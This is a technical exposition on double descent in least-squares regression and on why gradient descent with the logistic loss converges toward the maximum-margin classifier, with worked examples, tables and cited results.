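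In general, a new input's component outside the span of the n existing ones has an average squared length of p − n. With p = 1,000 this is 900 when there are 100 examples and only 10 when there are 990. Nakkiran shows that a new example raises F by about (1 + F)/(p − n). Treating n/p as a continuous variable u turns this into a differential equation,

dF/du = (1 + F)/(1 − u),

whose solution starting from F = 0 is u/(1 − u), or 1/(κ − 1). The derivation is heuristic, but random matrix theory gives the same limit rigorously. X and its transpose have the same nonzero singular values, so below the threshold one can swap n and p, which gives F = κ/(1 − κ). Both expressions diverge at κ = 1.

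The same calculation explains why the variance falls past the threshold. In that region X has n nonzero singular values, one per example, and adding features can only raise them. When p is much larger than n, random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so every s_j² is close to p and F is about n/p.

The peak can have the same cause when the features are not independent. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, traces the peak in random-feature and kernel models to the same divergence of variance. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) cites a lower bound by Holzmüller, which implies that the error of unpenalised regression on noisy targets diverges at the threshold.

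### The risk formula, with numbers

Above the threshold there is also a bias. Gradient descent can learn only the part of w* that lies in the span of the training inputs. For random inputs this is a random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space, and it captures on average a share n/p = 1/κ of the signal strength r² = ‖w*‖². The rest is lost. Hastie and colleagues prove that in the proportional limit the excess risk is

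σ²κ/(1 − κ) for κ < 1, and

r²(1 − 1/κ) + σ²/(κ − 1) for κ > 1.

For σ² = 1 and r² = 5 the values are:

| κ | Bias² | Variance | Excess risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

The squared length of the fitted weights follows a similar pattern. It is 14 at κ = 0.9, 14.5 at κ = 1.1 and 0.6 at κ = 10. Belkin and colleagues also saw the norm peak in their random-feature experiments.

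A model that always predicts zero has excess risk r² = 5, and the fitted model does worse than that between κ = 0.83 and κ = 1.25. Past the peak, the risk falls to a minimum of about 3.5 near κ = 1.8, then rises back towards 5 because the growing loss of signal outweighs the fall in variance. If the signal is no stronger than the noise (r² ≤ σ²), the risk above the threshold falls steadily but never gets below that of predicting zero.

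In this setting the error descends only once, after the peak. Below the threshold the bias is zero and the variance grows with κ, so the risk rises from zero to the peak. The minimum risk past the peak is higher than the risk of any model with κ below about 0.77, and the best model has κ near zero. This is partly an artefact of the setup. The formula holds r² fixed and assumes that the truth depends on exactly the p features in the model, so when κ is near zero a few features carry the entire signal. Each point on the curve is a different problem, and in each one the model already has every relevant feature, so a larger model has none to add. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also warns against reading the limit at large κ as a claim about deep networks, which learn their features and can exploit structure in the inputs.

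### More data can hurt

If p stays constant while n grows, the formula describes a single fixed problem. Nakkiran plots this case for p = 1,000, r² = 1 and σ = 0.1, and simulations averaged over 50 trials agree closely with the theory. The excess risk is 0.19 with 900 examples, rises to 1.0 with 990, which is as bad as always predicting zero, and falls to 0.1 with 1,100.

Going from 900 examples to 990 reduces the squared bias from 0.1 to 0.01, because the span of the inputs covers more of w*, but raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.99. The model must match each added noisy target exactly, even though the new input has only a small component outside the span of the earlier ones. A similar effect may explain why the transformers did worse with 18,000 sentences than with 4,000, though nobody can write down their singular values in this way.

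### What makes the larger model the better one

Misspecification is one answer. Suppose the truth depends on many independent features and the model includes only p of them, which carry a share φ of the signal r². The missing features behave like extra noise, because the model cannot predict their contribution. Above the threshold Hastie and colleagues obtain

r²(1 − φ) + r²φ(1 − 1/κ) + (σ² + r²(1 − φ))/(κ − 1).

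Below the interpolation threshold, the risk is r²(1 − φ) + (σ² + r²(1 − φ)) κ/(1 − κ). Because φ rises with κ, adding features shrinks r²(1 − φ), a benefit that the earlier formula left out.

They let the missing share of the signal, 1 − φ, shrink as a power of 1 + κ. With 1 − φ = 1/(1 + κ)², and r² = 5 and σ² = 1 as before, the lowest risk below the threshold is about 4.6, at κ near 0.2. The risk is about 23 at both κ = 0.9 and κ = 1.1, a much higher peak than before, because the missing features add to the noise. It then falls to 4.1 near κ = 2.8, so the error now descends twice and the second minimum is lower. The gain is modest, since predicting zero gives a risk of 5, and the risk still rises again at large κ.

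Structured covariance can change the curve more. Below the threshold, correlations between features don't affect the risk, provided no direction has vanishing variance. Above it, the risk depends on how w* lines up with the directions in which the inputs vary most. If w* is spread evenly over all directions, the curve looks much like the one for independent features.

If w* lies along the high-variance directions, adding features can keep reducing the risk past the threshold. Hastie and colleagues study a model in which d hidden variables determine the target, and each of the p features is a noisy measurement of a mixture of them. Every new feature adds information about the same d variables, so as p grows the measurement noise averages out and the fit approaches a regression on the hidden variables themselves. One of their plots uses 20 hidden variables and 400 examples, which is enough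 to estimate that regression well. The risk in that plot falls steadily for all κ > 1 and is lowest as κ tends to infinity, the same shape that Belkin and colleagues found with real data.

The fit still matches every noisy target in this model. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) distinguishes the information about label noise that a model stores from the part that affects its predictions on new inputs. The stored amount is constant among minimum-norm interpolators as p grows, so it cannot account for the second descent. The part that affects predictions peaks near p = n, where the test error peaks, and then falls. In benign overfitting, this part tends to zero. For minimum-norm regression, this happens when the inputs have enough low-variance directions to absorb the noise, since new inputs barely vary along those directions.

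### Ridge regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regression minimises (1/n)‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖². For each singular value s_j of X, it replaces the factor 1/s_j with s_j/(s_j² + nλ), which goes to zero as s_j does. The penalty hardly affects the directions with large s_j and suppresses those with small s_j, which carry the noise.

For independent features the best penalty is λ = σ²κ/r². With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the formula of Hastie and colleagues gives excess risks of 0.74, 1.6, 2.0, 3.1 and 4.6 at the five values of κ in the table, with no peak. The penalty reduces the excess risk more than fivefold at κ = 1.1 but barely changes it at κ = 10, where the minimum-norm fit already has little variance. With p fixed, the error under the best penalty falls steadily as examples are added, and theorists have since extended this kind of result to correlated features. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which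 tests the model on each training example after fitting it to the others, can choose λ without knowing σ² and r² and gives the same risk in the limit.

Tuning the penalty also changes which model size is best. In the misspecified example above, the best-tuned ridge model has its lowest risk, about 3.2, almost exactly at κ = 1, where the unpenalised fit is at its worst. No minimum-norm fit of any size has a risk this low. In the hidden-variable model, the best penalty tends to zero at large κ, because the measurement noise in the features already adds roughly a constant to the diagonal of XXᵀ, as a ridge penalty would. In some settings the best penalty is negative.

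Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) separated the two ingredients of the peak in an engineering study, *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*. They reconstructed global sea-surface temperatures from a few sensors, using 1,727 weekly maps with 44,219 ocean points each, and described each map by the strengths of 100 spatial patterns. The sensors correspond to examples and the patterns to features. They tried all 16 combinations of four choices: how to place the sensors, whether to add measurement noise, whether to remove everything outside the 100 patterns from the data, and whether to regularise.

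The spike appeared only when the data contained a signal that the model could not represent, either noise or leftover temperature variation, and the sensors' matrix had very small eigenvalues, which amplified that signal. Eigenvalues this small occurred most often with about 100 sensors. With neither noise nor leftover variation, 100 sensors reconstructed the maps perfectly. Regularisation removed the spike in every combination. Engineers commonly use as many sensors as patterns, which Klishin and colleagues identify as the worst possible choice. They recommend fewer sensors with regularisation.

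### Curves with more than one peak

The threshold is at p = n only if the features vary in p separate directions. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) compares random projections, which have the usual peak, with linear echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed internal weights. In these networks the influence of old inputs fades so fast that, to numerical precision, the features vary in only a few directions. The number of directions stays far below the number of examples, so no peak appears.

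*Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* examines least squares on p random nonlinear features of d input measurements, with targets that are linear in the inputs plus noise. As n grows, the test loss can peak at n = d and again at n = p, because each feature behaves like a linear function of the inputs plus a remainder that acts as independent noise. The linear parts of all p features span only d directions, so their smallest singular values dip at n = d. The remainders fill all p directions, and their smallest singular values vanish at n = p.

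The peak at n = d comes only from noise in the targets. It is soft and visible only when the noise is heavy, because the remainders act as a built-in ridge penalty there. For the same reason, adding an explicit penalty or averaging ten models with different random features hardly changes it. Both methods flatten the peak at n = p, which also reflects the random draw of the features and therefore persists when the targets are noiseless. The activation function determines the relative size of the two peaks. An absolute-value function, which has no linear part, gives only the peak at n = p, while a purely linear function gives only the one at n = d. In neural networks, the peak at n = d forms early in training and the one at n = p forms late, as expected if the latter depends on directions with tiny singular values.

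The data alone can also make the error peak more than once. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, consider examples that do not all vary in the same directions, as when synthetic examples are less diverse than real ones. Suppose that half of the n examples vary along only a quarter of the p features and the other half vary along all of them. At κ = 2, the restricted half has n/2 examples and n/2 features, so it is at its own threshold and the error peaks. At κ = 2/3, the restricted half has more than enough examples to determine its weights. The other half then has n/2 examples to determine the remaining n/2 weights, so the error peaks again. The error does not peak at κ = 1.

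Huang and colleagues prove a general rule that locates the peaks from the pattern of which examples have no variance along which features. Data augmentation also creates such patterns, because the altered copies of one example depend on each other. In their simulation, with 100 examples and five copies, the original data gave the usual single peak and the augmented data gave more. They also found two peaks in gene-expression data pooled with synthetic samples. If every example varies at least a little along every feature, and the examples share the same principal directions, the only peak is at κ = 1, however much the variances differ.

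## Why gradient descent on the logistic loss finds the maximum-margin classifier

Gradient descent on the squared loss converges to the exact fit nearest its starting point. On the logistic loss with separable data, the weights instead grow without bound, so we study the direction in which they grow.

A single training example shows how gradient descent behaves differently on the squared and logistic losses. With input (1, 1), target 2 and starting weights w = (5, −3), the squared loss is already zero, so gradient descent stays where it is. If the same input is instead a positive example for a classifier, each step on the logistic loss adds a positive multiple of (1, 1) to the weights. From the same start, w = (5 + s, −3 + s) with s growing without bound, so the direction of w tends to (1, 1)/√2. This is the SVM's direction for that one point, and gradient descent converges to it from every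 other start too.

Soudry and colleagues proved that, with many examples, the direction of the classifier trained by gradient descent still converges to that of the SVM. This is less obvious with many examples because scaling up any separating classifier drives the loss to zero without changing its direction, so a low loss does not favour any one separating direction.

### The theorem and its assumptions

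To shorten the formulas, let x_i now stand for the input multiplied by its label, as in the folded four-point example. The data are then separable if some vector w* has w*·x_i > 0 for every i.

The theorem makes three assumptions besides separability. The loss ℓ(z) must be smooth and positive and must decrease to zero as z grows. Its slope must have an exponential tail, which means that −ℓ′(z) approaches a multiple of exp(−az) for some positive a, with a relative error that itself shrinks exponentially. The learning rate must also be small enough. For the logistic loss summed over the examples, it must be below 8/s², where s is the largest singular value of the data matrix X. For the four points from earlier, s² = 8, so any learning rate below 1 works. Then, from any starting point,

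w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the hard-margin SVM solution and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. Dividing by the length of w(t) gives w(t)/‖w(t)‖ → ŵ/‖ŵ‖. For almost every dataset ρ(t) stays bounded. "Almost every" means that random data from a continuous distribution have this property with probability one.

For the logistic loss, the limit on the learning rate is unnecessary. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that gradient descent converges to the same direction with any constant learning rate, even one so large that the loss rises and falls during training.

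The exceptional datasets are those in which a point lies exactly on the margin but has zero dual weight. Suppose the two folded points are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The SVM solution is (1, 0), which gives both points a score of exactly 1, but the first point alone determines it. With the exponential loss exp(−z) and very small steps, w_1 grows like log t and w_2 like log log t. The direction still tends to (1, 0) because log log t grows more slowly than log t, but the remainder is unbounded. If the second point moves slightly in almost any direction, the dataset is no longer exceptional.

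### Why the nearest points take over

The first step is to show that the weights really do go to infinity. If w* separates the data, then

w*·∇L(w) = Σ ℓ′(w·x_i) (w*·x_i),

which is a sum of negative terms, so the gradient is never zero at any finite w. With a small enough learning rate, however, gradient descent on a smooth loss always drives the gradient to zero. This can happen only if every score w·x_i grows without bound, and then the loss goes to zero as well.

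In each step on the logistic loss, example i contributes x_i multiplied by η/(1 + exp(z_i)). For large scores this multiple is nearly η exp(−z_i), the multiple for the exponential loss. At z_i = 5 the two differ by less than 1 per cent. The logistic and exponential losses therefore behave alike late in training, although they differ for examples with negative scores.

Suppose that the direction of w has settled at some unit vector v, so that z_i = ‖w‖(v·x_i), where v·x_i is the point's distance from the boundary. As Sutherland sets out, the multiples for two points i and j then have the ratio

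exp(−‖w‖ (v·x_i − v·x_j)).

If point i is farther from the boundary than point j, this ratio goes to zero as ‖w‖ grows. If we add a positive point at (2, 2) to the four-point example and w points along (1, 1), the new point is 2.83 from the boundary and the support vectors are 1.41 from it. The new point's multiple is 24 per cent of a support vector's when ‖w‖ = 1 and less than a millionth of it when ‖w‖ = 10.

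Late in training, practically every step is a non-negative combination of the points nearest the boundary. The weights are the starting point plus the sum of all the steps, and they grow without bound, so the starting point and the early steps become negligible. The limiting direction v must then be a non-negative combination of the points nearest its boundary. When v is rescaled so that those points have a score of 1, it meets the KKT conditions for the SVM, so v is the maximum-margin direction.

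This argument assumes that the direction of w settles, though it could conceivably swing back and forth between support vectors. It settles because a tilt corrects itself. If w tilts towards one support vector, that point's score rises and its multiple shrinks exponentially. The other support vectors then have relatively larger multiples, which turn w back towards them.

### A short proof for the exponential loss

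Soudry and colleagues turn this self-correction into a proof that takes only a few lines for the exponential loss ℓ(z) = exp(−z) and gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. In this limit w moves continuously, with velocity

dw/dt = Σ exp(−w·x_i) x_i.

Assume that every support vector has a positive dual weight α_i and that the support vectors are linearly independent, which holds for almost every dataset. Then there is a fixed vector w̃ with exp(−w̃·x_i) = α_i for every support vector. Define the remaining error as

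r(t) = w(t) − ŵ log t − w̃.

If ‖r(t)‖ stays bounded, the theorem follows, because ρ(t) = r(t) + w̃. Its rate of change satisfies

½ d‖r‖²/dt = Σ exp(−w·x_i) (x_i·r) − (1/t) ŵ·r.

Split the sum into support vectors and other points. A support vector has ŵ·x_i = 1, so exp(−w·x_i) = (1/t) α_i exp(−x_i·r). Since ŵ = Σ α_i x_i by the KKT conditions, the support vectors and the last term together come to

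(1/t) Σ α_i (exp(−q_i) − 1) q_i, where q_i = x_i·r.

No term in this sum can be positive, because q_i and exp(−q_i) − 1 have opposite signs whenever q_i is nonzero. Any error along a support vector therefore makes ‖r‖ shrink, so these errors are self-correcting.

The other points all have ŵ·x_i ≥ θ for some θ > 1. Each contributes exp(−w̃·x_i) t^(−θ) exp(−q_i) q_i, and since exp(−q) q ≤ 1, this is at most a constant times t^(−θ). The integral of t^(−θ) from 1 to infinity is 1/(θ − 1), which is finite. So these points can increase ‖r‖² by only a finite amount over all of training, and ‖r‖ stays bounded.

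The strict inequality θ > 1 is essential. If the second-nearest points are only slightly farther away than the support vectors, θ is close to 1 and the bound is large but finite. The full proof, for ordinary gradient descent and other losses with exponential tails, follows the same plan but must also control two more sources of error: the finite size of the steps and the small difference between the loss and an exact exponential. The errors from each add up to a finite total.

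Soudry and colleagues also show that ρ(t) converges to w̃ when the support vectors span all the training inputs. In that case, the starting point has no lasting effect except through its component perpendicular to every input, which gradient descent never changes.

### The four points again

For the four-point dataset one can solve the gradient flow exactly. The folded points are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), each appearing twice. Starting from zero, symmetry keeps the two weights equal, so write w = (u, u). Every point then has a score of 2u, and the flow reduces to

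du/dt = 4 exp(−2u),

whose solution is u = ½ log(1 + 8t). Therefore

w(t) = (0.5, 0.5) log(1 + 8t).

The SVM solution is ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), so the weights point in exactly the right direction from the start. The total loss is 4/(1 + 8t). For large t, log(1 + 8t) is close to log t + log 8, so the remainder tends to (0.5, 0.5) log 8, or about (1.04, 1.04). This limit agrees with the definition of w̃. Splitting each dual weight of 1/4 equally between a point's two copies gives α_i = 1/8, and the limit gives each point a score of log 8, so exp(−log 8) = 1/8 = α_i.

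A start away from the symmetric line shows the correction at work. Let w begin at (2, 0), which separates the data but has a margin of only 0.5 and points 45 degrees away from the SVM direction. The difference between the two weights then obeys

d(w_1 − w_2)/dt = 2 exp(−z_b) − 2 exp(−z_a),

where z_a is the score of (0.5, 1.5) and z_b the score of (1.5, 0.5). As long as w_1 exceeds w_2, z_b exceeds z_a and the right-hand side is negative, so the difference shrinks while both weights keep growing. By the time the weights sum to 10, they are about (5.16, 4.84), less than 2 degrees from the SVM direction. Getting there takes a time of about 2,700, because the scores grow only logarithmically.

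### Which losses lead to the maximum margin

The exponential tail is what lets the nearest points dominate. An earlier result on explicit regularisation shows most clearly how fast a loss must decay for this to happen. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss and let λ shrink to zero. They prove that on separable data the minimiser's direction tends to the SVM's if, for every ε between 0 and 1,

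ℓ(t(1 − ε))/ℓ(t) → ∞ as t grows.

For the exponential loss, this ratio is exp(εt), which goes to infinity as t grows. For ℓ(t) = 1/t, it is 1/(1 − ε) at every t.

The proof compares two separating directions with margins m_1 > m_2. At length t, the total loss of the first direction is at most nℓ(tm_1), because all n points have margin at least m_1. The total loss of the second is at least ℓ(tm_2), because its nearest point alone contributes that much. Under the condition, ℓ(tm_2) exceeds nℓ(tm_1) once t is large enough, so the direction with the larger margin then has the lower loss. As λ shrinks, the minimiser grows longer, so in the limit its direction must have the maximum margin.

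Rosset and colleagues' result concerns the minimiser of a penalised loss, whichever algorithm finds it. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, connect it to plain gradient descent. For each length B, let w̄(B) be the weight vector with the lowest loss among those of length at most B. They prove that, for any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero and small enough steps, if either the gradient descent weights or w̄(B) as B goes to infinity have a limiting direction, the other has the same one. The main reason is that, while the weights are shorter than B, a gradient step never moves them farther from w̄(B).

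With a slowly decaying loss, the limiting direction can have a poor margin. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 copies of the folded point (1, 0) and one copy of (0, 1). The SVM direction is (1, 1)/√2 regardless of the number of copies, with a margin of 0.71. Gradient flow on the exponential loss, started from zero, gives w_1 = log(1 + 1,000t) and w_2 = log(1 + t). The difference between them never exceeds log 1,000, about 6.9, so their ratio tends to 1 as both grow, and the direction converges to the SVM's. If the loss is instead 1/z for large z, w_1 grows like (3,000t)^(1/3) and w_2 like (3t)^(1/3). Their ratio tends to 10, which leaves a margin of only about 0.1.

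Ji, Dudík and colleagues prove that this can be worse on other datasets. For a loss with tail z^(−b), the margin can fall in proportion to n^(−1/(b+1)) as n grows, even though the best possible margin stays constant. They also construct a loss that alternates between exp(−z) and 1/z infinitely often, for which the direction of w̄(B) never converges.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result beyond exponential tails to losses that decay faster than every power of z, including exp(−√z) and the probit loss, which comes from the normal distribution. The theorem assumes that the weights and the gradients converge in direction, which Soudry and colleagues prove for exponential tails.

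The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) fails for a different reason. It reaches zero at a finite score, so gradient descent stops as soon as every score is at least 1. At the weights (2, 0), the four points have scores of 1 and 3, so the hinge loss is zero. Gradient descent started there never moves, and the margin stays at 0.5, while the maximum is 1.41. With a vanishing penalty on the length of the weights, the hinge loss does lead to the SVM, because the penalty selects the shortest weight vector with zero loss.

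Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, describe the limit geometrically. For the exponential loss, let q_i be example i's share of the total gradient, so the shares are positive and add up to 1. Each step moves the weights along Σ q_i x_i, a weighted average of the folded points. Gradient descent changes the shares so that this average becomes as short as possible, and its smallest length equals the maximum margin. In the four-point example, the averages form the line segment between (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). The point on it nearest the origin is (1, 1), at a distance of √2. Other losses constrain the shares differently, so they can have a different limit.

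### Boosting came first

Researchers had already studied an implicit bias of this kind in boosting. AdaBoost trains simple classifiers one after another, concentrates each on the examples that its predecessors handled badly, and takes a weighted vote. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) trained it with decision trees on a letter-recognition dataset. A single tree had a test error of 13.8 per cent. With five trees, the training error was already zero and the test error was 8.4 per cent. With 1,000 trees, which had more than two million nodes in total, the test error was 3.1 per cent. Test error therefore kept falling after interpolation, two decades before Belkin and colleagues published their double descent curves.

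They attributed the improvement to the margins of the votes, which kept changing after the training error had reached zero. An example's margin is the weight of the votes for the correct label minus the largest weight for any wrong label, as a fraction of the total weight. After five rounds, 7.7 per cent of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. They also proved a bound on the test error that depends on these margins and not on the number of trees, though they considered it too loose for numerical predictions.

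The connection to gradient descent is that AdaBoost minimises the exponential loss of a linear model whose features are the outputs of the simple classifiers. It does so by coordinate descent, changing one weight at a time, namely the one with the largest gradient. The margin it tends to increase divides by the sum of absolute weights where the SVM's divides by their Euclidean length:

L1 margin = min over i of (w·x_i) / Σ_j |w_j|.

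Gradient descent and coordinate descent can favour different classifiers. Suppose the only data point, multiplied by its label, is (2, 1). Gradient descent from zero moves along (2, 1), which is the SVM direction. Coordinate descent always changes the first weight, because the gradient for that weight is twice as large, so it moves along (1, 0). This direction has the largest L1 margin, 2, compared with 5/3 for (2, 1).

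Standard AdaBoost does not always reach the maximum L1 margin, and Rudin and colleagues found a dataset on which it falls short. Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, proved that multiplying its steps by a small constant brings the margin close to the maximum, for both the exponential and the logistic loss. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, had shown that boosting approximately minimises its loss under a limit on the sum of absolute weights, which loosens with more rounds. Gradient descent does the same with a limit on the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

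This work left open whether maximum-margin classifiers predict well. In their paper on loss functions, Rosset and colleagues observed that statistical intuition and some experiments favoured keeping a penalty, although classifiers close to the maximum margin had often done reasonably well in practice. They considered this question critical to the practical importance of their theorem.

### Intercepts and more than two classes

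The theorem covers classifiers without an intercept b. If b is added as the weight on a constant feature of 1, gradient descent approaches the SVM that also penalises b², which can move the boundary a long way. Suppose there is one input feature, with a positive example at 5 and a negative example at −1. The standard SVM puts the boundary halfway, at 2. With the constant feature, multiplying each example by its label gives (5, 1) and (1, −1). The shortest (w, b) that gives both a score of at least 1 is (0.5, −0.5), which puts the boundary at 1 and leaves the negative example as the only support vector. Subtracting 2 from both inputs first, so that they are 3 and −3, makes the two methods agree. The classifier that gradient descent approaches therefore depends on where the origin of the inputs is, unlike the standard SVM.

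With K classes, a linear model has one weight vector w_k per class and predicts the class with the largest score. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which generalises the logistic loss. For an example x with correct class y it is

−log( exp(w_y·x) / Σ_k exp(w_k·x) ).

Here x is the raw input, since there is no longer a sign to fold in. Soudry and colleagues prove that, for almost every separable dataset and small enough steps, each weight vector behaves as w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t plus a bounded remainder. The vectors ŵ_k solve the multi-class SVM:

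minimise Σ_k ‖w_k‖² subject to w_{y_i}·x_i ≥ w_k·x_i + 1 for every i and every wrong class k.

The correct class's score must exceed each wrong class's score by at least 1, and the support vectors are the examples for which some wrong class's score is exactly 1 lower. With two classes, the solution has ŵ_1 = −ŵ_2, each half as long as the ordinary SVM vector, and the boundary is the same. Rosset and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for the limit as the penalty goes to zero.

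### Data that no linear classifier separates

If the classes overlap, lengthening w eventually raises the loss, because examples on the wrong side of the boundary get ever more negative scores. The logistic loss then typically has a single finite minimiser, and gradient descent converges to it, as in ordinary logistic regression. The length of w matters here because it determines how confident the predictions are.

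Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, also cover the case in between, where only part of the data is separable. They put an example in the separable part if some direction classifies it correctly while putting no example on the wrong side, although other examples may lie exactly on the boundary. The remaining examples conflict with each other. Gradient descent then follows a ray,

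v̄ + r ū, with r growing forever.

The finite vector v̄ minimises the loss on the conflicting examples. The unit vector ū is the maximum-margin direction for the separable part, among directions perpendicular to all the conflicting inputs.

For instance, suppose three examples share the input (0, 1), two labelled positive and one negative, and a fourth, positive example is at (1, 0). No classifier gets all four right. The three conflicting examples involve only w_2, and their loss is lowest when the predicted probability of a positive label is 2/3, which happens at w_2 = log 2. The fourth example involves only w_1, which grows like log t. So the weights follow the ray (r, log 2), and their direction tends to (1, 0). That direction would give a new point at (0, 1) a score of zero, so its predicted label depends on w_2, the finite part of the weights.

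Data with continuous features almost never fall into this mixed case. If some direction puts no example on the wrong side and a few exactly on the boundary, a slight tilt will usually move those few to the correct side too, making the data fully separable. The mixed case arises mainly with repeated inputs or yes/no features. With continuous features, logistic regression therefore has a finite minimiser when there are too few features to separate the classes, and gradient descent approaches the hard-margin SVM when there are enough.

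## How slowly the margin is reached and what stopping earlier changes

On separable data, gradient descent drives the training loss down quickly but approaches the SVM direction very slowly. Both rates follow from w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t) with bounded ρ(t). A support vector has ŵ·x_i = 1, so its score is log t plus a bounded amount and its loss shrinks like 1/t. The length of w(t) grows only like log t, so the normalized vector differs from the SVM direction by order 1/log t, and the margin falls short of its maximum by the same order. Soudry and colleagues prove that these rates are tight. On the exceptional datasets where ρ(t) is unbounded, the directional error can be of order log log t/log t.

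For the exponential loss and a constant learning rate, Ji and Telgarsky prove that the error in the direction is at most of order log n/log t, and that this bound is tight in both n and t. Because log t grows so slowly, the constants matter.

### Four points with unequal weights

The four-point dataset reached the SVM direction immediately because its two folded points had equal weight. Now give (0.5, 1.5) weight 10 and (1.5, 0.5) weight 1, as if the first point appeared ten times. The SVM is unchanged, because repeating a constraint adds nothing. The exponential loss becomes

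L = 10 exp(−z_a) + exp(−z_b),

where z_a = 0.5w_1 + 1.5w_2 and z_b = 1.5w_1 + 0.5w_2. Write u = w_1 + w_2 and v = w_2 − w_1, so that z_a = u + v/2 and z_b = u − v/2. Gradient flow from zero then obeys

du/dt = 2 exp(−u) (10 exp(−v/2) + exp(v/2)),

dv/dt = exp(−u) (10 exp(−v/2) − exp(v/2)).

The difference v grows until 10 exp(−v/2) = exp(v/2), which happens at v = log 10, or about 2.30. With v at that value, du/dt = 4√10 exp(−u), so u is about log t + log(4√10), or log t + 2.54. The SVM direction is (1, 1), and the tangent of the angle between it and w is v/u:

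tan(angle) ≈ 2.30/(log t + 2.54).

| Time t | Training loss | Angle from SVM | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| just after 0 | 11 | 22° | 1.04 |
| 10³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 12° | 1.23 |
| 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8° | 1.30 |
| 10¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.4° | 1.36 |
| limit | 0 | 0° | 1.41 |

Between t = 10⁶ and t = 10¹², the loss falls a millionfold while the direction moves by less than 4 degrees. The direction comes within 1 degree of its limit only at about t = 10⁵⁶. The flow corrects the imbalance between the weights only by a fixed amount, log 10, which becomes negligible only as w grows longer. With 1,000 copies instead of ten, v tends to log 1,000 and the angle at t = 10⁶ is about 20 degrees, which shows where the log n in Ji and Telgarsky's rate comes from.

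### Why test loss can rise while test error falls

Suppose the SVM misclassifies some new point, so that its score ŵ·x (with the label folded in) is negative. As w(t) grows, the score heads to minus infinity like log t. The logistic loss of a large negative score is nearly the size of the score, so

average test loss ≈ log t × average of max(0, −ŵ·x).

A single misclassified example in a validation set (held-out data for monitoring training) makes the validation loss grow without bound, whether or not the boundary is getting worse.

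In the reweighted example, test error falls while test loss rises for the two test points (1, −0.8) and (1, −3), both labelled positive. At t = 10⁶ the weights are about (7.05, 9.30), which misclassify both points, and the two logistic losses add up to 21.8. At t = 10¹² the weights are about (13.9, 16.2), which classify (1, −0.8) correctly. But the score of (1, −3) has dropped from −21 to −35, and the total loss has risen to 35.1.

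Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in 2018 when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. From epoch 50 to 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. The norm of the last layer's weights roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. They concluded that practitioners should use the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop.

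The run is stronger evidence for that advice than for the idea that a slowly growing margin keeps improving the classifier. By epoch 400 the validation error was already 9.1 per cent, and the training error was 0.07 per cent, not quite zero. The remaining 3,600 epochs lowered the validation error by only 0.2 points. This is also a single run of a nonlinear network trained with momentum, a case the theorem does not cover.

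### Growing the steps as the loss shrinks

Plain gradient descent slows down because its steps are proportional to the gradient, which shrinks along with the loss. Dividing each step by the current loss removes this slowdown. In the reweighted example, du/dt is exactly 2L, so after the division u grows at a constant rate of 2. The weights follow the same path, only faster. They come within 8 degrees of the SVM direction at time 8 instead of 10⁶, and within 1 degree at time 66 instead of 10⁵⁶.

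For the exponential loss, each step then moves w by the full weighted average Σ q_i x_i, whose length is at least the margin, so the length of w grows in proportion to t rather than log t. Nacson and colleagues showed that a normalised scheme converges to the maximum margin at a rate of (log t)/√t. Ji and Telgarsky improved this to (log n)/t by analysing the shares q_i.

Later work gives faster rates. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists a margin gap of order log t/t² for accelerated methods, which combine normalised steps with momentum. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites an exponentially adaptive learning rate that converges at a linear rate, so the gap shrinks by a constant factor per step.

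### Constant steps that make the loss oscillate

Another way to speed up training is to keep the learning rate η constant but make it far larger than classical theory allows. The loss then oscillates at first. Neural networks often train this way, in a regime called the edge of stability. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* shows this in a linear classifier for 1,000 handwritten zeros and eights, where the loss oscillated at learning rates of 0.1 and above. The direction still converges to the SVM's, and the paper proves that the long-run rates stay the same, 1/t for the loss and 1/log t for the direction. The proof assumes that the support vectors span the data and have positive dual weights, and its constants grow exponentially with η.

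With large steps, the logistic and exponential losses no longer behave alike. For example, the folded points (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1) have SVM direction (1, 0). If gradient descent starts at w = (0, 1) with step size η = 4, the second weight under the exponential loss goes from 1 to −8.4 and then to about 10,900. Each overshoot produces a larger gradient, so the second weight flips sign at every step and the loss diverges. Under the logistic loss, each example's coefficient in the gradient is at most 1, so the second weight can never exceed η in size.

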